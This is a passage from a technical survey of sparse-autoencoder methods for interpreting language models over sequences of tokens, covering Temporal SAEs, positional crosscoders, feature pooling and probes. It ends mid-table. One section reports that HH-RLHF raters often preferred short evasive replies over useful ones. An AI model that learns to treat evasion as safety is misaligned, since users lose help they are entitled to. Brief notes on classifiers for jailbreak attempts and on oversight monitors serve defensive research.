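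Reconstruction gets worse by only 0.01 at most, but the features are no easier to label. Automatically written descriptions of the Temporal SAE's features scored 0.81 on Pythia-160M, compared with 0.83 for the nested SAE and 0.85 for BatchTopK, and all three scored 0.83 on Gemma-2-2B. Absorption was slightly higher than in the nested SAE (0.24 against 0.22), and each concept was split over more features on average (2.19 against 1.96). These differences are small compared with the spread of the scores, but they do not support the paper's claim that the Temporal SAE has fewer split features. Training also needs more memory, because each batch must include the previous tokens' activations.

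Luo and colleagues reproduced the smoothness result on one model but not the other. They retrained the Temporal SAE as a baseline for their own method, using the same layers, dictionary size and sparsity budget. On Gemma-2-2B they obtained the original values, 0.10 for the high-level block and 0.15 for the low-level block. On Pythia-160M the order was reversed, with 0.18 for the high-level block and 0.11 for the low-level block.

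It isn't clear why. The different weights on the two reconstruction errors may have contributed, if the original training run did use equal weights. Codes can also satisfy the contrastive loss without being smooth on this measure. If every feature in a code doubles in strength at the next token, the cosine similarity is still 1, but the smoothness score registers a jump.

Luo and colleagues also applied their measure of empirical persistence, but it did not clearly separate the two blocks. This suggests that being in the high-level block is an unreliable sign that a feature represents something long-lasting in the model.

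### Texts joined end to end

The method's usefulness to a reader is clearest when texts are spliced together. In the sequence of Newton, genetics and the Bhagavad Gita described earlier, the Temporal SAE's strongest features changed where one text met the next. A feature labelled "Worship and spiritual practices" became active during the Gita.

A second sequence joined a biology question about herbicide, a letter Charles Darwin wrote in 1832, the Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and a question about abelian groups. Bhalla and colleagues plotted the Temporal SAE's eight most active features on Gemma-2-2B. Most rose or fell at the joins and varied little in between, and in the biology question the pattern repeated once for each answer option. Features of the baseline SAEs were noisier or stayed active over the entire sequence. The labels of the Temporal SAE's features cover both subject matter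 ("math concepts") and wording and style ("numbers and years", "formal language"). Wording and style also last for a whole passage, so the loss favours them just as much.

Some features stayed active after the text had moved on to an unrelated passage. The researchers interpret this leakage as a sign that the model retains earlier context and that the Temporal SAE reveals it. The encoder's design partly supports this interpretation. Its only input is the current activation, so whatever triggers the feature must be present there, and attention could have brought it from the earlier passage. But training may also have made the encoder unusually sensitive to faint traces of earlier context. In ordinary documents the next token nearly always continues the same subject, so keeping a feature active usually lowers the loss. A feature can therefore be active on a mathematics question partly because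 a biology question came before it, and a reader who takes the feature as a description of the current sentence will be misled.

Splicing unrelated documents together makes the changes in content easy to find. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) used a prompt that moves abruptly from a soccer goal to a rainstorm to a library, and examined the high-level block of a Temporal SAE trained at layer 6 of Pythia-160M. The block followed a smoother path through the prompt than an ordinary SAE, scoring 41.8 against 68.5 on a measure of how much the path winds. But it barely separated the scenes, scoring 0.10 for contrast at their boundaries, compared with 0.02 for the ordinary SAE and 0.66 for the paper's own method. It still grouped occurrences of "and" by word rather than by scene. These scores come from a single prompt in a paper that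 proposes a competing method, but they show that a representation can be smoother without marking where the content changes.

### Finding patterns in safety data

Bhalla and colleagues also applied the method to Anthropic's HH-RLHF data set, which contains pairs of assistant responses and records which one a human rater preferred. Developers use such data to train models to be helpful and harmless. The researchers took the first 1,000 examples from the harmlessness part, averaged each feature's strength over each response, and looked for features that were stronger in the rejected responses.

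Several of the 15 largest differences concerned harm or conduct, including "crime and malicious activities", "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions" and "etiquette and social behavior guidelines". Others seemed irrelevant, such as "transition words and phrases", "legal and formal language", "quotes and speech", "the word the" and "phone numbers". The largest difference was for "varied text concepts", which is a very vague label.

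When the researchers read the examples behind the irrelevant features, they noticed that the rejected responses were often longer. A count confirmed this, with rejected responses averaging 49.2 tokens and preferred ones 37.8. In many pairs, one response was harmful and the other was useless, and raters preferred the useless one, which was often a single sentence that ignored the request. When one user asked why Detroit was so dirty, the preferred response asked the user the same question back, while the rejected one explained industrial pollution. A model trained on these preferences could learn to treat short, evasive answers as safe.

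A token count would have revealed the difference in length, but only if someone had thought to count, which is a fair argument for unsupervised features. The features with surface labels also tracked the difference in length more closely than the safety-related ones did, consistent with the researchers' explanation. A nested SAE run on the same data returned features for bicycle components, data management and ecosystems.

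The comparison relies on people judging which labels look relevant and doesn't measure how well either list predicts the raters' choices. The result also concerns subject matter. A response that warns against a crime and one that helps plan it could both activate "crime and malicious activities", and the case study doesn't test whether the feature distinguishes them.

### Whether smoothness indicates meaning

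The high-level features are trained to change slowly from token to token, so their slowness isn't independent evidence that they represent meaning. A feature that encoded an arbitrary ID for each document would stay constant within each document and would lower the contrastive loss.

The best reply from Bhalla and colleagues is the topic probe, in which the high-level features predict subject labels not used in training, and do so better than the features of an SAE that differs only in lacking the contrastive term. Luo and colleagues found weaker evidence of this when they retrained the Temporal SAE. In a two-dimensional plot of tokens from five MMLU subjects, its high-level block separated the subjects only to a limited extent.

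Luo and colleagues also object that the experimenter decides in advance how many features are slow. The training data doesn't determine this share, yet it affects the results. In the ablation, enlarging the slow block from 20% to 50% lowered accuracy on part of speech and raised it on source passage. When Luo and colleagues let each feature learn its own duration, most turned out to be short-lived and a few long-lived, with no natural dividing line between them. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that two levels are crude and propose several, for books, paragraphs, sentences and tokens, though each new level would increase the memory and computation needed for training.

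### Why adjacency favours topics over events

Many things worth detecting in a text happen at one point. Der and colleagues observe that conceptual features in per-token SAEs are often active at scattered positions, and give this as a reason for averaging over a span instead of training neighbouring tokens' features to match. A similar problem occurs in sensor data and other time series. According to *Divide and Contrast* (2026), when events follow each other quickly, neighbouring time steps often differ in meaning, and contrasting all consecutive steps encourages trivial alignment.

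In language, the effect depends on whether a feature represents an event or a state. A feature for the moment a writer abandons a plan would be active at one token, making that token's code differ from those of both neighbours. The contrastive loss penalises such a feature in the high-level block. A feature for "now following the second plan" would change only once in a 200-token text with one change of plan at the midpoint. It would differ across just one of the 199 adjacent pairs, so the loss would penalise it only slightly.

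A code that changed partway through a text would gain very little under the contrastive loss, because the mismatched pairs come mainly from other texts, and the topic is usually enough to tell those apart. This loss is lowest when the code stays constant throughout each text and shares no features with the code of any other text. Only the reconstruction loss rewards the high-level block for registering a change within the text, and a change of plan that keeps the same vocabulary may alter the activation only slightly. Drawing mismatched pairs from elsewhere in the same text might help, but Bhalla and colleagues did not try it. Their variant with distant partners works against registering such changes, since it also pulls together tokens on either side of a change.

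The low-level block can still learn features for events, but any it learns are mixed in with thousands of features for grammar and wording, where a reader looking for strategy would have no reason to search first. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that smooth features could track a model's state and reveal significant changes in its behaviour. Their experiments test only changes of subject. Later work, such as *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared temporal designs on an event within a line of reasoning, the point where a model backtracks.

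## Features defined over a window of positions

The contrastive loss pushes separate codes to agree, which discourages features that mark a single event. A crosscoder doesn't need this loss because it gives several activations one shared code. Each activation still has its own encoder and decoder, so a feature can add one direction at the first token and a different direction at the next.

### From layers to positions

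The crosscoder was introduced in October 2024 to solve a different problem. A feature often stays in the residual stream for many layers, and SAEs trained separately on each layer must each learn it again. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) give a hypothetical circuit in which two features combine to form a third. Per-layer SAEs would describe this circuit with 13 features and many arrows, most of which show only that a feature persists into the next layer. An ideal crosscoder would need three features.

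Let $x^{(\ell)}$ be the activation from source $\ell$, which in their case is a layer. The crosscoder computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell}W^{(\ell)}_{\text{enc}}x^{(\ell)}+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat{x}^{(\ell)}=W^{(\ell)}_{\text{dec}}z+b^{(\ell)}_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The evidence from all sources adds up to one code $z$, and each source then has its own decoder to rebuild its activation from that code.

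In an 18-layer model, the decoder directions of most features drifted substantially from layer to layer, though much less than chance would predict. A crosscoder feature therefore counts as a single feature because it is active on the same inputs, even where its direction changes. A crosscoder's sources can also be different models. With a crosscoder of a million features, Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with the same layer before fine-tuning, and found between four and five thousand features specific to each version. They describe all of these results as preliminary.

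Positions are a third kind of source, and Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, already list them beside layers and models, although their own crosscoder compares two models at a single token. Take a window of $T$ consecutive tokens that begins at position $s$, and number the slots in it from 1 to $T$. Substituting slots for layers gives

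$$z_s=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{T}W^{(i)}_{\text{enc}}x_{s+i-1}+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left\|x_{s+i-1}-W^{(i)}_{\text{dec}}z_s-b^{(i)}_{\text{dec}}\right\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_j z_{s,j}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left\|d^{(i)}_j\right\|_2 .$$

Here $d^{(i)}_j$ is the decoder direction of feature $j$ in slot $i$. A TopK or BatchTopK version drops the last term and instead limits the number of active features per window. Unlike the per-token loss, this loss generally changes when the token order changes, because each slot has its own weights.

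### A claim and its retraction

Suppose a window has two slots, and each activation contains some amount of a "claim" direction and some amount of a "retraction" direction, perpendicular and of length one. A crosscoder feature reads the claim direction in slot 1 and the retraction direction in slot 2, with a bias of −1.5. Its strength is then

$$\max\left(0,\;\text{claim}_1+\text{retraction}_2-1.5\right).$$

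| Window | Claim in slot 1 | Retraction in slot 2 | Feature strength | Average of the two activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, then retraction | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | half claim, half retraction |
| Retraction, then claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | half claim, half retraction |
| Claim, then claim | 1 | 0 | 0 | all claim |

The first row could be "The bridge opened in 1923. No, that's wrong." and the second "No, that's wrong. The bridge opened in 1932." Averaging the activations makes the two rows identical, and so does taking the average or maximum of per-token features over the window. A smoothed feature, which has nearly the same strength at both tokens, indicates at most that the passage contains a claim and a retraction. The crosscoder feature distinguishes the two rows, and a reader can see the order in its decoder, which adds the claim direction in slot 1 and the retraction direction in slot 2.

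The example makes the crosscoder look better than it is in two ways. First, its encoder adds evidence and applies a threshold, which only approximates requiring both parts. A claim with an amount of 1.8 and no retraction after it would also activate the feature, at a strength of 0.3. Second, the invented activations contain no context. In a real model, attention can copy information about the claim to the token where the writer withdraws it, and a per-token SAE could then have a feature for "taking back an earlier statement" active at that token. The window helps only with the part of the pattern that the model has not already combined at a single token.

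The sparsity rule affects whether training would produce the joint feature or two separate features, one for a claim in slot 1 and one for a retraction in slot 2. If every strength and every direction's length is 1, the penalty in the loss above is $1\times(1+1)=2$ for the joint feature and $1+1=2$ for the separate pair. The joint feature doesn't lower the penalty, and the dictionary needs the separate features anyway because writers don't retract most claims.

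Lindsey and colleagues compare this penalty with one that combines the lengths as $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx1.41$, which would favour the joint feature. They used the simple sum in all their experiments, partly because it allows a fair comparison with the losses of per-layer SAEs. TopK favours the joint feature even more strongly, since it counts one active feature instead of two. A topic is an easier case under any of these rules because one entry can replace $T$ entries, one per slot, and the dictionary's limited size is reason enough to merge them. A temporal crosscoder can therefore learn topics readily even when its loss gives little reward for learning sequences of events.

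### What a window costs

A per-token SAE with 16,384 features on Gemma-2-2B has about 75 million encoder and decoder weights. A crosscoder with the same number of features has about 377 million for a window of five tokens and 1.5 billion for a window of twenty, which approaches the size of the model itself. Sentences are often longer than twenty tokens, and assistant replies run to hundreds.

Training compute grows in the same way. A crosscoder over layers takes as much compute to train as a set of SAEs, one per layer, each with the same dictionary size as the crosscoder. Lindsey and colleagues found that the crosscoder reconstructed better than per-layer SAEs when both had the same total number of features, but needed about twice the compute to reach a given loss at large budgets. It described the whole model far more concisely, with fewer active features in total for the same error. These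 ratios may not hold for crosscoders over positions. The residual stream passes most of a vector directly from one layer to the next but has no such connection between tokens, so neighbouring tokens may have less redundancy to merge.

Lindsey and colleagues also tried restricting each feature to a few adjacent layers. The loss improved steadily as they widened the range, and no narrow range gave most of the benefit of a wide one.

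The window's fixed length is a harder limit. If a writer makes a claim and retracts it forty tokens later, a five-token window never contains both. Position inside the window matters too, because each slot has its own weights, so a pattern learned in slots 1 and 2 does not transfer to slots 2 and 3. If the claim and the retraction take one token each, a five-token window can hold them in four arrangements when they are adjacent and ten when other tokens may come between them, and in the worst case each arrangement needs its own feature.

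Moving the window forward one token at a time solves part of this. The pattern then appears at every possible position, so a feature for slots 1 and 2 will activate on it in one of the windows. But the crosscoder still has to reconstruct the other windows that contain the pattern, so training still rewards shifted copies of the feature, and a reader sees several features in quick succession for one event. Overlap also removes much of the saving in length. With $k=3$, the 21-token bee passage has nine active entries in three separate windows of seven tokens, but 45 in the 15 windows that a one-token step produces. Separate windows, however, can split a pattern at a boundary.

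A crosscoder of this kind also reads ahead. The joint feature in the example describes the claim in slot 1 partly by what comes after it, which was not available to the model when it processed that token. This does no harm when researchers study a finished text, but a live monitor would have to wait until the window is complete. Lindsey and colleagues tested a "weakly causal" version for layers, in which a feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. The equivalent for tokens would read one position and write forward, but it could no longer detect an ordered pattern by reading both of its parts.

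Training code also can't shuffle individual activations. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025), whose method also depends on token order, turned shuffling off altogether. Shuffling whole windows, as Bhalla and colleagues do with pairs, would keep the order inside each window and still mix texts in a batch.

### Whether a feature uses its whole window

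Researchers usually judge how widely a crosscoder feature extends by the length of its decoder direction at each source. If the lengths are similar everywhere, they call the feature shared. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) show in *fmxcoders* that this can be badly misleading. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight middle layers of four models, including Gemma-2-2B, and measured each feature's "coherence", which is the sum of its dependences on all the layers divided by its dependence on the layer it depends on most. Dependences of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give a coherence of 2, and equal dependence on all eight layers gives 8.

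Average coherence was above 7 when dependence on a layer was measured by the length of the decoder direction. It was only about 2 when dependence was measured by setting that layer's activations to zero at the crosscoder's input and recording how much the feature's strength changed. Features that depended on few layers mostly responded to surface patterns such as digits and punctuation, while those that depended on many layers responded to concepts such as US states. Standard crosscoders also did worse than per-layer SAEs on probes.

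This happens because the objective sums reconstruction error over sources and doesn't require a feature to draw evidence from more than one source or to mean the same thing at each. The loss for a window of tokens has the same form, so a "window feature" could be a per-token feature that depends only on slot 3 but helps reconstruct all the others. Results on layers can't settle whether this occurs, because adjacent layers, unlike adjacent tokens, are close to copies of each other. The same test is easy to apply to windows by blanking out one slot at a time and checking whether the feature's strength changes.

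Decoder lengths can also mislead in the other direction. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to compare languages and historical periods, warns that a penalty on feature strengths can shrink a feature unevenly, so that a shared feature looks specific to one source. It checks whether the feature's direction also explains part of the other sources' activations and, if so, relabels the feature as shared. In a window of tokens, the same error would make a long-running topic look specific to the second position.

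Demou and colleagues build the crosscoder's weights for all layers from a small shared set of patterns, which also saves parameters. During training, they hide each layer from the encoder at random but still require the decoder to reconstruct it. Together, these changes roughly doubled coherence under the blanking test, cut reconstruction error by 25 to 50%, and raised probe scores above those of per-layer SAEs.

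The second change, randomly hiding positions, could make the crosscoder worse at learning features for events in a text. If the evidence for a retraction sits in one position, hiding that position removes it. Training would favour features the crosscoder can recover from the remaining tokens, such as topic, language and style. This would probably increase the bias towards long-lasting properties that already affects the Temporal SAE.

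### The comparison on TempBench

The main evidence for crosscoders over positions comes from *Crosscoding Through Time*, whose full title continues *Sparse Feature Discovery Across Sequence Positions* and which appears in the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML for 2026. (In 2025, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut used the same main title for a study whose sources are checkpoints from a model's training. A feature there can belong to an early or a late checkpoint, but not to an early or a late token.)

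The ICML researchers call their design a temporal crosscoder and test it on TempBench, a benchmark they built with two synthetic and four real-world settings. Temporal crosscoders beat both conventional and other temporal designs in the two synthetic settings. They also came first in two of the four real-world settings, which the researchers say is more than any other current architecture. The synthetic results show that the method can find the kinds of temporal structure the benchmark contains, but the mixed real-world results are a better guide to how it handles language. The abstract names neither the tasks nor the competing architectures, so the wins and losses can't be matched to the drawbacks described above.

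In backtracking, a model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point. Temporal crosscoders detected backtracking at a 40% higher rate than conventional SAEs and were 15% more effective at inducing it. It is unclear from the abstract whether these percentages are relative or absolute. If a conventional SAE detected half of all cases, a relative gain of 40% would bring the rate to 70%, and an absolute gain would bring it to 90%.

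A detection rate also means little without a false alarm rate, since any detector finds more cases when its threshold is lower. Both backtracking figures use conventional SAEs as the baseline, so they do not measure any advantage over a Temporal SAE or another design that uses neighbouring tokens. They also do not show that the features respond to more than the word "wait". When Troitskii and colleagues amplified features linked to that word, the model often repeated it endlessly.

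Some of the gain in detection may come from the window itself. A crosscoder takes $T$ activations as input where a per-token SAE takes one, so it has more chances to detect backtracking if the signs can appear at any of several tokens. A fair comparison would use a per-token SAE whose features are combined over the same $T$ tokens. If the crosscoder still performed clearly better, the order of the tokens would be a plausible reason.

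## Pooling token features into one description of a text

Unlike a crosscoder, pooling requires no new training and no window of fixed length. A researcher runs an ordinary per-token SAE over a text and combines each feature's strengths across the tokens into a single number, so the whole text becomes one vector with one entry per feature. The SAE can be one that another group has already trained and labelled.

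### What each rule discards

Let $z_{t,j}$ be the strength of feature $j$ at token $t$ of a text with $T$ tokens. The common rules are

$$\max_t z_{t,j},\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{t,j},\qquad \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{t,j},\qquad z_{T,j},$$

which are the maximum, the sum, the mean and the last token's value. Thresholded pooling turns one of these into a yes or no by comparing it with a cut-off. With the maximum and a cut-off of zero, the entry records whether the feature was active anywhere.

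Suppose a text has 200 tokens. Feature A is active once, at strength 10. Feature B is active on 150 tokens, including the last one, at strength 1.

| Rule | A | B | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 10 | 1 | how often the feature was active |
| Sum | 10 | 150 | whether the total came from one strong activation or many weak ones |
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.75 | the same, and also the length of the text |
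| Last token | 0 | 1 | every earlier token, except for what attention carried forward |
| Active anywhere | 1 | 1 | both strength and frequency |

The maximum ranks A first, which suits screening conversations for a single threat, while the mean ranks B first, which suits sorting documents by subject or tone. Within one text, the sum and the mean rank features in the same order because they differ only by the factor $T$, but they give different results when comparing texts of different lengths. Ranking features also assumes that their strengths share a scale, which they often don't. If A usually peaks at 40, a strength of 10 is weak, so it helps to divide each feature's strength by its typical peak before ranking.

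Apart from the last-token rule, all of these pooling rules ignore token order. They also don't record which features were active together. A review that praises the food and criticises the service can have the same pooled entries for praise, criticism, food and service as a review that does the reverse.

The mean does have one useful property. Because the decoder is linear,

$$W_{\text{dec}}\bar z+b_{\text{dec}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat x_t,$$

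where $\bar z$ is the mean-pooled code. Decoding it therefore gives the average of the token reconstructions, and the maximum offers nothing comparable. But no rule can restore an amount that the encoder has already set to zero, so a topic feature that flickers will have a mean below the topic's true level.

When Der and colleagues ranked features for assistant replies, they found by inspection that the maximum captured a reply's general character far less reliably than the sum did, as expected from the example. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the maximum, mean, sum and active-anywhere values together rather than choosing one, computing them over records of agents playing the board game Diplomacy.

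### How length distorts the result

The next table compares three features in texts of different lengths. Feature A is active once, at strength 10, and feature B is active on three quarters of the tokens at strength 1. The last column is for a third feature, which has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of activating by mistake on each token.

| Tokens in the text | Sum for B | Mean for A | Chance of at least one mistaken activation |
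|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 200 | 150 | 0.05 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 0.005 | 86% |

The sum for B grows in proportion to length, even when the texts are equally formal or equally about bees. The mean for A shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer, so a single threat in a long document hardly affects it. The maximum and the active-anywhere rule tend to be higher for longer texts, because every feature has more chances to be active, correctly or by mistake. If one model writes longer replies than another, many features will therefore seem characteristic of the model with the longer replies.

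Researchers can limit the effect of text length by comparing texts of similar length or by splitting them into equal pieces. Taking the mean does not fully remove the effect. In the harmlessness data described earlier, several averaged features still correlated with response length.

### Classifying texts with pooled features

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), Gallifant, Chen and colleagues tested pooled features from published SAEs for Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Their tasks included detecting toxic text in several languages and recognising attempts to bypass a model's safety training. They summed each feature over all tokens, replaced the sum with 1 if it exceeded 1 and with 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on the results.

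They report macro F1 scores above 0.8. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, and the macro version averages it over classes. Middle layers did slightly better than early or late ones. They also tried keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest features at each token before summing. Keeping 50 worked better than keeping 20, but the thresholded sum of all features did about as well and was simpler to compute.

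The cut-off of 1 makes the result depend on the length of the text. A feature with strength 0.4 on every tenth token sums to 8 in a 200-token text, which is above the cut-off, but to 0.8 in a 20-token text, which is below it.

Gallifant and colleagues report that the pooled features generally beat both a word-count baseline and a probe on raw activations. However, the probe used only the last token's activations, while the SAE features came from every token, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the dictionary from the effect of pooling. The advantage also nearly disappears in an appendix on multilingual toxicity, which covers two versions of the 9-billion-parameter model, three layers, and both original and translated text. The SAE features scored higher in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in four and the same in one, and no gap exceeded 0.014.

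In another experiment, the researchers used pooled features of a question and its passage to predict whether the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter model would answer correctly. F1 was above 0.80 with the right passage and dropped by about 20% when they removed or swapped it. Features from the 2-billion-parameter model predicted the larger model's success about as well as the larger model's own features did, and the researchers suggest that a small model could help oversee a larger one. But the classifier may simply detect how hard the question is, or whether the passage contains the answer. A small model's features can capture either without any information about how the larger model reasons.

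### Probes on raw activations

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case against pooled features as classifiers. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their tests used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and read only the last token. The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on raw activations. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes.

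With so many methods, some SAE probe will win on some tasks by luck. The researchers therefore imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and applies it to the test data. They then checked whether making SAE probes available raised the practitioner's test AUC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

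SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement on average when Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half of the labels. SAE features might be expected to help more with such poor data, since a short list of meaningful features gives a classifier fewer ways to go wrong. SAE probes also often generalised worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. For example, a feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

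Those tests used the last token alone, so pooling might still have rescued the SAE. In a separate comparison, SAE probes on the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of data sets, and SAE probes on max-pooled features beat them on 19.6%. The researchers then gave the baseline a way to pool as well:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t\,(x_t\cdot v),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_{s=1}^{T}e^{x_s\cdot q}}.$$

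Training adjusts the vector $v$, which determines what counts as evidence at a token, and the vector $q$, which determines how much weight the token receives. If $q$ is zero, every token has weight $1/T$ and the rule is the mean. If $q$ is large, nearly all the weight can fall on one token, and the rule then resembles the maximum. The probe can therefore learn from the labels whether a task needs A or B ranked higher.

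Once this attention-pooled probe was available, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7%. The three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 data sets, although the paper describes a sample of 60. With either total, each percentage represents only a small number of wins.

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues found that SAE features worked slightly better than raw activations when both were pooled by taking the maximum over each text. But a single entry of a raw activation usually has no meaning of its own, so pooling raw activations this way works poorly. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that this weak baseline, or the use of a single data set, could explain the result.

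Kantamneni and colleagues raise a similar objection to Gallifant and colleagues, whose raw-activation probe saw only one token, and add that thresholding features gave no significant benefit in their own tests. Gallifant and colleagues reply that they used the whole dictionary, while Kantamneni and colleagues used a short list of features, and that the whole dictionary seemed to keep more of the signal for multilingual toxicity. A direct test would compare the whole thresholded dictionary with an attention-pooled probe on the same data. Better SAEs might also help, but across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including BatchTopK and nested SAEs, Kantamneni and colleagues found only a slight upward trend in probe scores that was not statistically significant.

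For a known category with labelled examples, then, a probe on raw activations is the better default.

### Looking for differences nobody has labelled

A pooled SAE vector describes a text in terms of thousands of features at once, before anyone has decided what to look for, whereas a probe can find only what its labels describe. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to uncover faults in data sets, but they could find the same faults with logistic regression. In one set of human and AI-written texts, both methods pointed to punctuation, because the AI texts ended in a full stop more often. However, the logistic regression started from labels marking which texts were AI-written, and it gives one combined direction, while an SAE gives a list of separate features.

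Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, built their method for cases without such labels. They ran each text through Llama-3.3-70B, applied a published SAE with 65,536 features, and took each feature's maximum activation over the text.

To compare two collections of texts, the researchers computed the share of documents in each collection where a feature was active and selected the features with the largest differences. A language model relabeled the top 200 features and condensed the labels into at most ten hypotheses, and another model checked each hypothesis against every response. When they compared Grok-4 with nine other models on 1,000 prompts, they found that Grok-4 more often clarified ambiguous questions (by 20 percentage points) and invited further interaction (by 46 points). Language models that compared the responses directly found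 smaller differences on average and cost two to eight times as much to run.

Checking the hypotheses guards against mistaken activations but doesn't control for response length. A longer response has more room for a clarification and a closing invitation, so part of such a difference could come from length.

The same vectors can reveal which properties occur together. If $p(i)$ is the share of texts in which feature $i$ is active and $p(i,j)$ the share in which both $i$ and $j$ are, the association is

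$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}.$$

This measure of co-occurrence is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that only ever appear together. Two features found in the same ten texts out of 1,000, and nowhere else, score 1, so the measure can pick out rare patterns. Jiang and colleagues discard pairs of features with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", to leave the surprising ones. They hid ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some of the artificial texts were in Croatian with many emojis, and others discussed baseball rules in slang. Their method recovered the planted associations, while whether a language model found them depended on the order in which it was given the texts.

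Their best evidence comes from 10,000 examples used to fine-tune the model Tulu-3. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompt co-occurred with a feature for "hope" in the response, because many answers to mathematics problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, especially for problems with several parts and a named character, and even for some coding questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu-3, never used it.

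The researchers confirmed this result in Tulu-3's behaviour, so it does not depend on trusting a feature's label. Counting repeated phrases might also have found the sentence, but it would have been less help in finding which prompts trigger it.

### Retrieving texts by a property

Retrieval lies between these cases because the user can describe the property but has no labelled examples. Jiang and colleagues select features whose labels fit the query and rank documents by a weighted sum of those features' pooled strengths. They compare this with a baseline that uses a language model to write phrases that might occur in a matching text, then uses a standard text embedding (a dense vector representing overall meaning) to find the documents closest to those phrases.

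The scores below are mean average precision. For each relevant text in a query's ranked list, the researchers calculated what proportion of the texts ranked at or above it were relevant. They averaged these proportions for each query, then averaged the results over all queries. Each collection contained 10,000 texts, and a language model judged which were relevant.

| Collection | Text embedding with phrases | SAE features | Both rankings combined |
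|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chat responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

The SAE features did clearly better on three collections and clearly worse on one. Combining the two rankings worked better than either method alone on every collection except reasoning traces, so the methods find partly different texts. One query was for responses in which a model is stuck in a repetitive loop. The plain text embedding returned passages about memory and context windows, while the SAE features returned passages that repeated themselves, such as a French sentence that kept repeating "de la peur".

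The quality of the labels limits this method. Only 61,521 of the 65,536 features had descriptions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the other descriptions may be missing because Goodfire, the company that published the SAE, removed many features related to harmful content. A search by label cannot find those features, some of which may be the ones a safety researcher would most want.

### Clusters and the pull of wording

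To cluster texts, Jiang and colleagues record only whether each feature is active anywhere in a text. They measure the similarity of two texts as the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. If each text has 40 active features and they share 20, the similarity is 20/60, or about 0.33. All features count equally, so one that is active only on the first word counts as much as one that is active throughout.

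The paper's clusters of film summaries may show this effect. Clustering with a text embedding grouped the summaries by genre, such as war stories and crime thrillers. When the clusters were based on all the SAE features, they instead reflected how the summaries began, with one group for "A" or "An" and another for "The story of". The paper reports identical accuracies for the two sets of clusters, which looks like a copying error, so we can't use those accuracies to tell which set is better.

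A user can steer the result by keeping only features whose labels match a chosen theme. For 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems, the researchers kept the 500 features with labels closest to "step by step reasoning". Text embeddings had grouped the solutions by the subject of the problem, but these features did not. But two of the three clusters had labels that named connecting words, "First" and "Then" in one and "so" and "since" in the other. Two solutions with the same calculations in the same order could therefore fall into different clusters because they used different connecting words.

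Filtering failed on tweets labelled by sentiment or emotion. The researchers found no combination of query and number of features that recovered the labels. General-purpose text embeddings also failed. One possible reason is that a dictionary may have many features for sadness and few for surprise. The similarity measure would then separate kinds of sadness more sharply than it separates sadness from surprise.

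## Averaging activations over a span before encoding

Researchers can average the activations over a span and encode the average once, instead of encoding each token and pooling the codes. The span then has a single code with a fixed limit on the number of active features, whatever its length. Pooling after encoding cannot recover a topic that the encoder has set to zero at many tokens. Averaging first preserves topics well, but it can erase a brief event before encoding.

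### The order of the two steps

Suppose a feature's strength is $\max(0,\,a-1)$, where $a$ is the amount of the feature's direction in the input. The table applies this rule to three signals in a text of 100 tokens.

| Signal | Encode, then take the maximum | Encode, then take the mean | Average, then encode |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=3$ at one token, 0 elsewhere | 2 | 0.02 | 0 |
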